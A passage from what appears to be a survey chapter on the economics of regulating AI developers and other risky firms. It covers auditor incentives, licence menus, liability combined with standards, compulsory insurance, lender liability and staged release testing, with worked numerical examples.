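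Suppose that an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and avoids disaster 40 per cent of the time. The product of these numbers is 0.6. Leaving aside the cost of safety measures, two unsafe companies together earn less than two safe ones whenever the product is below 1. But when companies copy whichever strategy has done well, they settle on safety without auditors only if the product is below one third. The example falls between these two values, in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where a good auditor could make both companies better off.

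A bounty for each unsafe company caught costs the government nothing unless an auditor finds something, but in the model it doesn't make companies safe. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the good auditor finds nothing and is left with its loss of 1, while the poor auditor earns zero. Auditors therefore don't invest in good methods, and companies remain unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

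Bova and colleagues propose what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every auditor an amount g and takes it back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The good auditor deters its companies and keeps the payment, earning g − 1. The poor auditor's companies are unsafe, so it loses the payment and earns zero. Auditors invest if g is above 1. More generally, the condition is

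g > (r_L − r_H)/(1 − p_L²),

where r_L and r_H are the profits of low- and high-quality auditors before the payment and p_L is the chance that a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company.

The simulations follow 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers. Almost no auditor invests with bounties, while many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone invest with vigilant incentives of 1.2. Once companies behave safely out of habit, an auditor can stop investing without immediate loss, and unsafe behaviour then returns. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), reports a weaker benefit with about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which matters if only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

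The payment can also be too high. At 1.2, auditors stop investing where companies would be unsafe regardless, because even good auditors would often lose the payment there. At much higher levels, auditors keep investing and slow down companies where, in the model, speed is worth the risk. A government agency with the same detection rate would remove all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, but would cause more of this unnecessary delay.

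The comparison favours private auditors partly because the basic model counts only harm to the companies themselves. Bova and colleagues also test a version that includes harm to others. When that harm reaches about 20 per cent of society's benefit from getting the technology early, overregulation becomes a minor concern, and they consider larger payments justified. The case for leaving auditing to a market is therefore weakest when the potential harm to outsiders is greatest.

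The scheme also assumes that the government learns about unsafe behaviour that an auditor missed. If it discovers only one missed case in ten, the poor auditor keeps its payment nine times out of ten, and g has to be above 10 instead of 1. If the missed behaviour matters only in a very rare disaster, the government may wait decades for evidence. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies independently, and they list collusion and capture by the industry as further risks.

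Companies may also pay for leniency. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to recent American proposals under which developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. In the model, if a lenient auditor can charge its clients 2 more than a strict one, the government has to pay more than 3 to make strictness worthwhile. Assigning auditors to companies and setting the fee itself would cost the government less.

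### Simple models or simple explanations

A modern prediction algorithm can have so many parameters that even a regulator who read them all would learn little about how it behaves. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat this as a principal-agent problem. A lender builds an algorithm to score loan applicants, and the regulator has different aims, such as equal treatment of minority applicants. The regulator can understand only a simple description of the algorithm, based on a few key variables.

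A regulator overseeing a lender's algorithms can require full transparency by allowing only algorithms simple enough to understand completely. This removes the conflict of interest but makes the predictions worse. Or it can allow complex algorithms and set conditions on their simplified descriptions, which preserves accuracy but lets the lender choose whatever the description omits. Blattner and colleagues show that full transparency can be best only if the regulator's ideal algorithm is easier to describe than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. This usually requires either a very large conflict of interest or a task that a simple algorithm does almost as well.

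Blattner and colleagues recommend describing an algorithm by the variables that reveal the conflict of interest, such as those that differ most between minority applicants and others, rather than by the variables that best summarise its average behaviour, as most explanation tools do. They relate this to the multitask problem. Each part of the scoring rule is a separate hidden action, and the regulator decides which of them to look at.

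A test of the policies used credit records and a scoring model with more than 500 variables, trained on over 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Conditions on a general-purpose description of the model cut the gap to 0.9 points, and conditions on a targeted description cut it to nearly zero while the score still predicted default well. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

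The targeted description worked because the regulator knew in advance what the lender might do wrong. When the concern is discrimination, a bank regulator knows which groups to compare. But a regulator worried about an AI system's hidden weaknesses might not know where to look, and a description aimed at the wrong behaviour would leave the firm able to change what matters without the regulator seeing it.

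### Rules that only compliant providers accept

Regulators can test a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings, but these tests have random errors, so a good system can fail a short test and a bad one can pass it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can use such tests to make every compliant provider choose to enter the market and every non-compliant one choose to stay out.

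In Singh and colleagues' model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn depending on its test results, from zero to some maximum above the fee. The provider knows the probability distribution of its system's test results. The regulator does not, but has defined which distributions count as compliant. The menu works if every compliant provider has a licence on which it expects to earn more than the fee, and no non-compliant provider does.

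By the theorem, such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. "Convex" means any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

To see why the non-compliant set must be convex, suppose systems A and B both break the rule, but a service that sends half its users to each satisfies it. The menu must then contain a licence on which the mixed service expects to earn more than the fee. Its expected earnings are the average of what A and B would expect to earn on the same licence, so at least one of them must also expect to earn more than the fee, and its provider will enter despite breaking the rule. Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a standard result in geometry guarantees a boundary between that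 set and any given compliant distribution. This boundary defines a licence on which only providers on the compliant side expect to earn more than the fee.

Ordinary checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a regulator requires scores above 0.8 on both a privacy test and a security test. One system scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.7 on security, and another scores 0.7 on privacy and 1.0 on security. Both fail, but an even mixture of the two scores 0.85 on each test and passes, so no menu can enforce this checklist perfectly.

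The regulator can instead extend the non-compliant set until it is convex, which in this example means requiring an average score above 0.9. This rule excludes every system that fails the checklist, but it also excludes a provider that scores 0.85 on both tests. A looser rule, such as an average above 0.8, is also enforceable but admits both of the unbalanced systems. The regulator therefore has to choose between excluding some good providers and accepting some bad ones.

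When a requirement concerns an average, the licence can work as a bet. Suppose more than 80 per cent of a system's answers must be safe. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and the regulator multiplies it by 1.1 for each safe answer and by 0.6 for each unsafe one. For a provider at exactly 80 per cent, the average multiplier is 1, so it cannot expect to gain. At 70 per cent the average is 0.95, and at 90 per cent it is 1.05. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues set the fee at 15 and the licence's maximum value at 250, which 90 safe answers out of 100 would be enough to reach.

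That experiment used pictures of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water. One model was trained in the usual way and often relied on the background, while a second was trained to do well on the hardest groups of pictures. After 300 samples used to set up the test, the second model's licence grew to 250, while the first never recovered its fee of 15. The two models did about equally well on the easy pictures, so nearly all the difference came from unusual ones, such as waterbirds on land.

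Another experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to stay below 0.6. The regulator used a convenient but slightly biased estimate of this difference. Providers found it worthwhile to enter only when their true difference was about 0.45 or less, so some compliant providers stayed out. The error was cautious, but society would still lose those providers' services.

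The licence has an advantage over a fine when firms have few assets. The firm pays the fee in advance and can lose no more than that, so the regulator never has to collect a penalty from a bankrupt firm. But the firm needs enough cash for the fee, and the regulator needs the power to limit the firm's earnings, which is a much stronger power than the right to test its products.

Singh and colleagues assume that providers care about expected earnings and know their own performance, and that no provider's earnings depend on another's. They also take each provider's performance as given, so the theorem covers who enters the market, not how much effort a firm makes. For example, a firm that expects to earn 3 above the fee with a compliant system will stay out if making its system compliant costs 5. The regulator would have to make the licence generous enough to cover that cost without letting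 non-compliant firms profit.

The guarantee also covers only what the test measures. If preparing for the test raises a firm's score but takes staff away from safety work that is harder to measure, the regulator faces Holmström and Milgrom's problem again. The regulator can make such preparation less useful by drawing test cases at random from the system's real use, but it still cannot reward the search for dangers that no test yet covers.

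## Combining regulation with liability and insurance

A safety standard covers only the effort that an inspector can verify. Liability gives a firm an incentive to make every kind of effort, but this incentive is weak if the firm is poor or hard to trace. Lawmakers commonly use both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), combining the two can work better than using either alone, and the standard should then usually be lower than if it were used alone.

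### A low standard backed by liability

In Shavell's model, firms differ in how much harm they would cause in an accident. Each firm knows how much harm it would cause, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms, so it must set one standard for all. When regulation is used alone, the best standard is the effort that would be efficient for a firm posing the average harm, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Under liability alone, each firm adjusts its effort to the harm it could do, but not by enough.

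In this example, the accident probability is again 1/(1+d). An accident would cause harm of 4 at half the firms and 196 at the other half. Every firm has assets of 196, which effort does not reduce, and investigators trace a quarter of accidents to the firm responsible.

| Policy | Effort of low-harm firms | Effort of high-harm firms | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 9 alone | 9 | 9 | 19 |
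| Liability alone | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Standard of 1 with liability | 1 | 6 | 18.5 |
| First-best | 1 | 13 | 15 |

Without liability, cutting the standard from 9 to 1 would be very harmful because the high-harm firms would also cut their effort to 1. With liability, they would cut it only to 6, so the regulator can set the standard by considering only the low-harm firms. Shavell's general rule similarly sets the standard so that the last unit of required effort costs as much as it saves, on average, among the firms that would otherwise do less than the standard.

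In Shavell's example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, the standard should fall to $70, and it affects only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance of suit, the standard should be $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, it returns to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no firm takes more care than the standard requires.

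Shavell also considers a regulator that has information about the danger that firms lack. The regulator should set a higher standard when the risk is greater than firms believe, and no standard when the risk is far enough below what they believe, because fear of liability then already makes them careful enough.

All of this assumes that the regulator can verify the effort it requires. If it can verify only part of that effort, the standard can cover only that part, and liability has to motivate the rest. This combination works badly if meeting the standard protects a firm from lawsuits, as in the firewall example. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, a firm that satisfies the regulations can still be liable.

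### Whether liability needs the help

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeating the same mistake. If courts know that investigators trace only a quarter of accidents, they can order each firm they catch to pay four times the harm. In the example, a low-harm firm would then expect to pay 4 per accident and choose an effort of 1. A high-harm firm still cannot pay more than 196, so its effort stays at 6. Liability alone then achieves the 18.5 that previously required a standard as well. Schmitz proves that when all firms are equally wealthy and courts scale damages in this way, using both instruments is never better than using the more effective one alone.

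But firms differ in wealth. Suppose half the firms of each kind can pay any damages and the rest own nothing. Liability alone then costs society 57.5 on average, because the poor firms make no effort, and a standard of 9 alone costs 19. Combining liability with a standard of about 7.2 costs 18.4. The standard makes the poor firms take care, and liability makes the rich high-harm firms exceed the standard. The combined standard is below 9 because it also binds the rich low-harm firms, which would otherwise choose an effort of 1.

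A regulator could reduce the cost further, to 17, by setting a standard of 9 for poor firms and none for rich ones. Schmitz points out that combining regulation with liability is then no longer useful, since each firm responds to only one of them, but doubts that the law would allow a rule that treats people differently according to their wealth.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the working paper behind their 1990 article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give a different reason for using both regulation and liability. Their firm can pay, and victims always sue, but the rule is negligence and the firm doesn't know how much care a court will demand. Suppose harm is 100 and the firm is at the efficient effort of 9, with an even chance that a court would find this insufficient. Another unit of effort costs 1 and reduces expected harm by 1. The firm expects to pay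 for only half of that harm, so the reduction saves it 0.5. The extra unit also raises the firm's chance of satisfying the court, and each percentage point is worth 0.1 to the firm. The firm therefore goes beyond 9 if the unit raises that chance by more than five percentage points, and stops short of 9 if the increase is smaller.

A firm takes too little care when it is very uncertain about the court's standard, and too much when it is slightly uncertain. A regulatory minimum helps only when the firm would take too little care. The minimum should be below the efficient level because it also convinces the firm that courts will demand more than the minimum, so the firm raises its effort.

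Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found a gap in the proof, which assumes that accidents for which courts find the firm liable are no worse than average. They closed the gap by assuming that courts award the average harm and that the probability of an accident is independent of the court's view. Schmitz later raised an objection that is harder to answer. A standard alone would produce the efficient effort in this model, so it is unclear why society would use liability at all. Shavell's model explains the use of liability because its regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones.

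In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach find a further case for using both liability and regulation when money cannot fully compensate victims, as with a death, and potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk.

### Requiring firms to own more

If a firm takes too little care because it has too little to lose, a lawmaker can require it to hold more assets before it may operate, and the regulator never has to observe its effort. In the example with a harm of 100, requiring a firm with assets of 25 to hold 100 would raise its effort from 4 to 9 and cut the total cost from 24 to 19. A requirement of 64 achieves most of this reduction, with an effort of 7 and a cost of 19.5.

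A strict asset requirement would close firms that cannot raise the money, including some that benefit society. For example, a business that earns 30 is worth 6 to society even when a firm with assets of 25 runs it carelessly. When the potential harm is very large, no realistic requirement would bring effort close to the efficient level. If an accident would do harm of 10,000, the efficient effort is 99, but a firm with assets of 64 chooses only 7.

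### Compulsory insurance and the insurer's view of effort

A firm that could never pay for a disaster may be able to pay a yearly insurance premium, but the premium improves the firm's care only if it depends on that care. Suppose that the firm with assets of 25 must insure against the harm of 100, that it pays the premium out of income, and that competition forces insurers to charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

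If the insurer can observe effort, it charges 100/(1+d). The firm minimises d + 100/(1+d) and chooses d = 9, just as a rich firm would under full liability. If the insurer cannot observe effort and covers everything, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and loses nothing in an accident. It therefore makes no effort, so the insurer expects an accident every time and charges 100.

The insurer can protect itself by making the firm pay the first 25 of any claim. The firm then stands to lose 25, as it did without insurance, so its effort is again 4. The premium is 15, because the insurer pays 75 in one case out of five.

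| Arrangement | Effort | Chance of accident | Firm's own cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4 | 20% | 9 | 24 |
| Full cover, premium depends on effort | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| Full cover, effort unobserved | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Firm pays the first 25, effort unobserved | 4 | 20% | 24 | 24 |

Insurance helps even in the last row, because the firm now bears the whole cost of its activity, so a business that earns 15 and costs society 24 no longer opens. The premium corrects the level of activity but not the level of care, as the tax on deployment does in Choi's model.

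Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model this problem for a company that sells automated medical diagnosis. The company can reduce errors by collecting more training data, and the insurer sees the resulting losses but not the effort. The insurer sets a premium and the fraction of losses that it will cover. It now faces the hidden-effort problem in place of the regulator, with the same participation and incentive constraints. Because the premium is fixed in advance, only the uncovered losses give the company a reason to collect data.

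In practice, an insurer usually learns something about effort, through inspections or from the firm's claims history. Suppose that it covers all of the harm H, and that whenever the firm reduces its expected harm by 1, its premium falls by a share m of that. The firm chooses effort so that (1+d)² = mH. Without insurance, a firm with assets A chooses (1+d)² = A. Full cover therefore increases effort only if

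m > A/H.

If a firm has assets of 25 and could cause harm of 100, the insurer has to pass on more than a quarter of any improvement for insurance to be better than none. If the harm is 10,000, the threshold falls to a quarter of one per cent. Even crude pricing can therefore be better than no insurance when the possible harm far exceeds the firm's assets, although effort remains far below the efficient level if m is small.

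Trout cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Trout also reports that the theory is divided on whether to require insurance or assets: asset rules may be better when a firm mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance may be better when it mainly controls the size.

### Making lenders and partners pay

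A third party that deals with the firm may know more about it than an insurer. The firm's bank sees its accounts, and a company that hires a waste contractor can visit the contractor's site. If the law makes these parties liable for harm that the firm cannot pay for, they have a reason to make the firm take care.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, shows that greater liability for lenders can also make accidents more frequent. Suppose the firm's lender has to pay victims 27 after every accident, on top of the 25 that the firm loses. Competing lenders pass this cost on by charging higher interest. They can collect the extra interest only when there is no accident, because an accident leaves the firm with nothing.

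If the extra interest is 9, the firm loses 25 in an accident and pays 9 otherwise, so avoiding an accident is now worth only 16 to it. Its effort falls from 4 to 3, and the chance of an accident rises from 20 to 25 per cent, though victims receive more money. The lender collects 9 in three cases out of four and pays 27 in the fourth, so it breaks even.

The example keeps the owner's stake fixed. Pitchford compares full, partial and zero lender liability with a rule requiring the owner to put in a minimum amount of equity. Partial liability and the equivalent equity rule are the most efficient, and partial liability can give victims more of the lender's money.

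The effect on interest depends on the loan market. A lender with little competition has profits it can give up, so it may respond to liability by charging accident-free firms less interest, which makes avoiding accidents more valuable to them. edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* reports British research that favours low lender liability where banks compete strongly and higher liability where they do not. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford agrees that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

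Hiriart and Martimort (2006), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, study a firm with limited assets that contracts with a wealthier partner and whose care nobody else can observe. Being able to seize more of the partner's wealth does not help a regulator that can control this contract, but if the regulator cannot control it, seizing more may improve welfare and can sometimes achieve the second-best. Pommey concludes that when a contractor may be unable to pay, the penalty should fall entirely on the company that hired it.

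American court decisions show that holding lenders liable only if they supervise a firm can discourage supervision. Under a 1980 federal law on hazardous waste, a bank could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's site if it counted as an "operator". *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) describes a case in which three lenders had financed the polluter or its site, and the court held only Mellon Bank liable because it had supervised the business more closely. In another case, a bank was liable because its part in the firm's financial management allowed it to influence the rest of the management. Banks therefore had a reason to avoid close supervision, although lenders are useful to a regulator because they can supervise firms closely. Making every large lender liable, whether or not it supervised, would remove this reason.

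The partner must also be able to pay. Jean Tirole analyses guarantors who may themselves be judgment-proof, in which case extending liability to them can cause further harm to others.

### Insuring the developers of advanced AI

In a 2025 article, Trout applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Trout explains in two steps when buying insurance reduces harm, even though it gives the buyer less reason to be careful.

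An insurer can improve a firm's care only if something is already distorting it. Trout finds several distortions among AI developers besides limited assets: they are racing for market share, rivals can use their safety research for free, and one company's accident could damage the reputation of all. Founders may also be overconfident. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them.

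The insurer must then do enough to outweigh the incentive it has removed. Trout's conditions concern the types of policyholder, risk and insurer, and the structure of the insurance market. Car insurers met these conditions when they jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Three insurers with 80 per cent of the market could organise this far more easily than millions of drivers could. In other cases, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

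Trout therefore proposes a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate rather than a broad, shallow and permissive one. It would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. The narrow scope helps with the hidden-effort problem because a specialist with a handful of clients can afford to send engineers to each of them, and a sole insurer need not fear that a rival will undercut it by asking fewer questions. A captive adds no outside money, so the developer still has only its own assets at stake.

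The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and if they cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that nuclear insurers faced the same lack of data. They modelled how accidents could happen and sent specialised engineers to inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company insuring American plants against liability to third parties, shared its findings with its clients.

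Members of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and this got the utility's two top executives dismissed.

This reply shows that insurers can monitor without accident statistics, but reactors changed slowly and engineers understood how they could fail. An AI insurer would have to keep up with systems that change every few months, and if a sole insurer misjudged them, no rival would expose the error. The condition m > A/H suggests that the insurer's pricing need not be very accurate to improve on a developer's own incentive. But m must be above zero for the dangers that matter, and it may be zero for them if the insurer rewards only tidy paperwork.

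### A cap on liability

The 2024 paper also proposes rules for the liability that the insurance would cover. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. Because the definition includes near misses, courts and insurers could learn from those too.

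Trout argues that a liability ceiling need not worsen the problem of limited assets. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a ceiling well above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave more money at stake than there is now. Without a ceiling, premiums would be prohibitive. Trout adds that raising the ceiling far beyond, say, $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

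The answer holds as a comparison with the present, but its last step is weaker. Once losses pass the ceiling, neither the developer nor the insurer gains anything by keeping a disaster from growing tenfold. Society may also need less activity. In Choi's financial-services case, almost all of the benefit of regulation came from reducing deployment. A low ceiling would therefore strengthen the case for a separate limit on deployment. Trout envisages the government as reinsurer for losses that no private insurer would cover, which leaves taxpayers bearing the risk that nobody has priced.

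### Punitive damages before the catastrophe

Gabriel Weil's 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* deals with disasters so large that no court could collect damages afterwards. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

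If small accidents and disasters have the same causes, a court can charge a firm for its disaster risk by adding to the damages for each small accident. Suppose the careful and careless firms from the earlier example, whose yearly chances of disaster are 1 and 4 in 10,000, each have small accidents a thousand times as often as disasters. If a disaster would do harm of 10,000, the court adds a thousandth of that, or 10, to the damages for each small accident. The careful firm then expects to pay an extra 1 a year and the careless firm an extra 4, which equals the yearly disaster harm each should expect to cause. A firm with assets of 25 can pay the extra 10 after a small accident, but it could not pay 10,000 after a disaster.

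The weak point is the link between small accidents and disasters. If the careless firm finds a patch that prevents three-quarters of its small accidents but no disasters, its extra bill falls from 4 to 1. Courts could limit punitive damages to failures that might have led to disaster, and charge more per accident as small accidents become rarer. But they would have to estimate how likely each kind of failure is to cause a disaster without having seen one, and a developer would have good reason to argue that its own accident could not have led to one.

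The punitive damages may also exceed what the developer owns. If the disaster would cause harm of 1,000,000, the extra charge is 1,000 per accident, and the firm with assets of 25 is judgment-proof again. Compulsory insurance could cover the charge, but the firm's effort would then depend again on how much of that effort the insurer can observe.

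## When the firm also knows more about the risk

Insurers, courts and regulators set premiums, damages and standards according to how dangerous they think a firm is, but the firm often knows its own risk better than they do. In the factory example, a regulator that did not know whether maintenance cost 3 or 1 had to impose the same cap on every factory. A regulator can sometimes do better by offering firms a choice, because a firm's choice reveals something about its risk.

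### Paying for private knowledge

The standard analysis is Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, a government pays a firm to carry out a project and sees its cost, but cannot tell whether a low cost reflects hard work or an easy job. A regulator that can measure harm has the same problem if it doesn't know how dangerous the firm's site was to begin with.

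Suppose that mines pollute rivers and the state pays to clean them. The yearly cleanup bill is 20 at a safe site and 25 at a dangerous one, minus the firm's effort d. That effort costs the firm d²/20. Four sites in five are safe, but only the firm knows which kind it has. The efficient effort is 10 at both kinds of site, because the last unit then costs 1 and cuts the bill by 1. If the state knew which sites were safe, it would pay every firm 5 to cover its effort and require the cleanup bill to be 10 at safe sites and 15 at dangerous ones.

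If the state has to rely on the firm's own account of its risk, a firm with a safe site can claim that the site is dangerous. It can then reach a bill of 15 with an effort of only 5, which costs it 1.25, and keep 3.75 of the payment. To get a bill of 10 from this firm, the state must pay it 8.75, so that it earns as much by telling the truth. Economists call this surplus of 3.75 an information rent.

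The state can reduce the rent by asking for less effort at dangerous sites, since a safe firm then gains less by pretending to be dangerous. Suppose that each unit of tax revenue costs society 1.25, because taxes discourage work and trade. The best menu is then:

| Option | Clean-up bill | Payment to firm | Effort | Firm's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for safe sites | 10 | 6.75 | 10 | 1.75 |
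| Meant for dangerous sites | 19 | 1.80 | 6 | 0 |

A safe firm that took the other option would need an effort of only 1 and would also earn 1.75, so it has no reason to lie. A dangerous firm that took the safe option would need an effort of 15 and would lose 4.5.

Cutting effort at a dangerous site from 10 to 6 adds 4 to the bill and saves 3.2 in effort. The remaining 0.8 comes from taxes, so it costs society 1. But the cut also lowers the payment to each safe firm by 2, which saves society 0.5. With four safe sites for every dangerous one, these savings total 2, so society gains 1 overall for each dangerous site.

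More generally, let c(d) be the cost of effort, f the share of safe firms, Δ the difference in danger between the sites and t the extra cost to society of raising a unit of tax. The best effort for dangerous firms satisfies

c′(d) = 1 − [t/(1 + t)] · [f/(1 − f)] · [c′(d) − c′(d − Δ)].

Effort is efficient when c′(d) = 1. Safe firms make the efficient effort in every case. For dangerous firms, the formula gives a value of c′(d) below 1 when safe firms are common or public money is expensive. If t is zero, the state doesn't mind paying the rent, and dangerous firms make the efficient effort too. With many kinds of firm, Laffont and Tirole found that the state can offer a range of cost-sharing rules. Firms with easy jobs choose a large fixed payment and bear most of any extra cost, while firms with hard jobs choose a smaller payment and bear less of it.

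The menu works only if the state keeps its word. Once a firm has chosen the dangerous option, the state knows that its site is dangerous and that raising its effort to 10 would save 0.8, so both sides could gain from a new contract. But if safe firms expected the state to offer one, they would claim to be dangerous too, and the state would have to pay them 8.75 again to stop them.

The menu also works only if the state can measure the harm every year and the firm knows its own risk. Both conditions may fail for new AI systems.

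### Taxes when developers and regulators disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer and a regulator who are both uncertain how much harm an AI system will do to outsiders. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot observe by how much. Neither would change its mind on hearing the other's opinion, so the developer's optimism reflects disagreement rather than private information about the harm.

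The model has two periods. In the first, the developer chooses how many people can use the system. More users make it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the system is. In the second, the developer can extend the release or withdraw the system.

An invented example shows why taxes fail. A system has 16 million potential users, and each pays the developer 10 per period, which is what the system is worth to them. Society thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that each user causes harm of 60 to others and a 50 per cent chance of no harm, so it expects harm of 30 per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, so it expects harm of 6. A first release to n million users reveals whether users cause this harm with probability √n/2, or with certainty if n is 4 or more.

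Suppose the regulator charges the developer for whatever harm occurs. The developer expects to pay 6 per user and earn 10, so it releases the system to all 16 million people at once, although society expects to lose 20 on each. With full liability, as in the benchmark, the charge would work if the developer shared society's beliefs. Even with shared beliefs, the developer would make the same mistake if limited liability capped its payments at its revenue of 10 per user.

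A tax set in advance at 30 per user, the harm that the regulator expects, stops the immediate release. After the first period, the regulator adjusts the tax to zero if the system proves harmless and to 60 if it proves harmful. The developer then loses 20 on each early user, which is exactly society's expected loss, but it overestimates how likely the test is to end well. A harmless system would earn 160 million in the second period. Society's expected gain from a test on n million users, in millions, is

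40√n − 20n,

which is highest at n = 1. The developer expects 72√n − 20n and therefore tests the system on 3.24 million people.

| Policy | Users in first period | Chance of learning the harm | Welfare as society expects it (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 16 million | 100% | −640 |
| Charge for actual harm | 16 million | 100% | −240 |
| Ban | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Tax equal to expected harm | 3.24 million | 90% | 7.2 |
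| Test on 1 million, then decide | 1 million | 50% | 20 |

A surcharge of 16 per test user would reduce this developer's test to 1 million users. But the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to calculate that surcharge. A developer that shared society's view would respond to the same surcharge by testing on only 0.31 million users. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because each would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a single tax rate per user generally cannot produce the right test size when developers' beliefs vary. A tax that confiscated all revenue from any release of the wrong size would work, but it would in effect be a cap.

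### Testing before release

The policy that achieves the social optimum in the model has two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for immediate release. If not, it limits the first release to the number of users society would choose, 1 million in the example. After the test, it permits full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the system.

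The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and bears at most a small part of the harm, so each wants a test at least as large as the limit allows and runs one exactly that size. If some developers were more pessimistic than the regulator, they would test on too few people, and the regulator would need to set a minimum as well.

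The test must meet three conditions. The regulator and the developer must both see the result. The result must concern the harm that full release would do to outsiders, which may have little to do with whether the testers are satisfied. And some possible results must justify release while others justify withdrawal. The test need not remove all doubt, and a developer may have to withdraw a system after a fairly reassuring result if enough uncertainty remains.

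The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a test on a million people can reveal what would happen with sixteen million. A system that distorts elections only once most voters use it would pass such a test. The model also requires that release be reversible. If the developer cannot withdraw the system, the test results come too late to be useful, and the regulator can only approve or forbid release based on what it already knows.

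In the model, the developer chooses only the number of users. For a regulator worried about hidden effort, the most important omission is that a real developer can also change its precautions. It might assign fifty people to watch for misuse during the test and five after approval. As with predictable audits, the regulator would have to repeat the test without warning or make approval depend on precautions it can verify.

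Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about risks before a wider release. In their economic model, a developer that would itself suffer from the harm may also choose to test, but on more people than society would want.

Which policy is better depends on whose beliefs about the risk are right, and Guerreiro and colleagues use society's. If the true chance of harm in the example is the developer's 10 per cent, charging for actual harm and letting the developer release at once is worth 208 million, compared with 76 million for the two-stage rule. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree little with them and can pay. They interpret the American reliance on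 liability as a bet that those conditions hold, and the testing provisions of the European Union's AI Act as closer to their own proposal.

### When the regulator does not know how the firm learns

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everyone sees the same test result, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the firm can learn privately as it develops or deploys a technology. The regulator doesn't know how much the firm will learn, if anything, and is unwilling to guess, so it judges each policy by the worst result that any pattern of learning could produce. Deployment is irreversible, and the firm is willing to go further than the regulator would at any given level of confidence.

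The best policy charges a fixed fee for taking part, sets a hard limit on deployment, and does not tax additional deployment below that limit. The fee matters only because the regulator values the revenue. A regulator that cares only about benefits and harms can drop the fee and set the limit at the level of deployment it would choose based on its initial information.

In an invented case, each unit of deployment α brings the firm 1 if the technology is safe and costs it 1 if it is harmful. A harmful technology also costs outsiders 0.1α² in total. The regulator thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the technology is safe, and the firm could deploy up to 100 units. With no further information, expected welfare is

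0.5α − 0.025α²,

which is highest at α = 10. The table shows how a limit of 10 performs when the firm finds out different amounts before it deploys.

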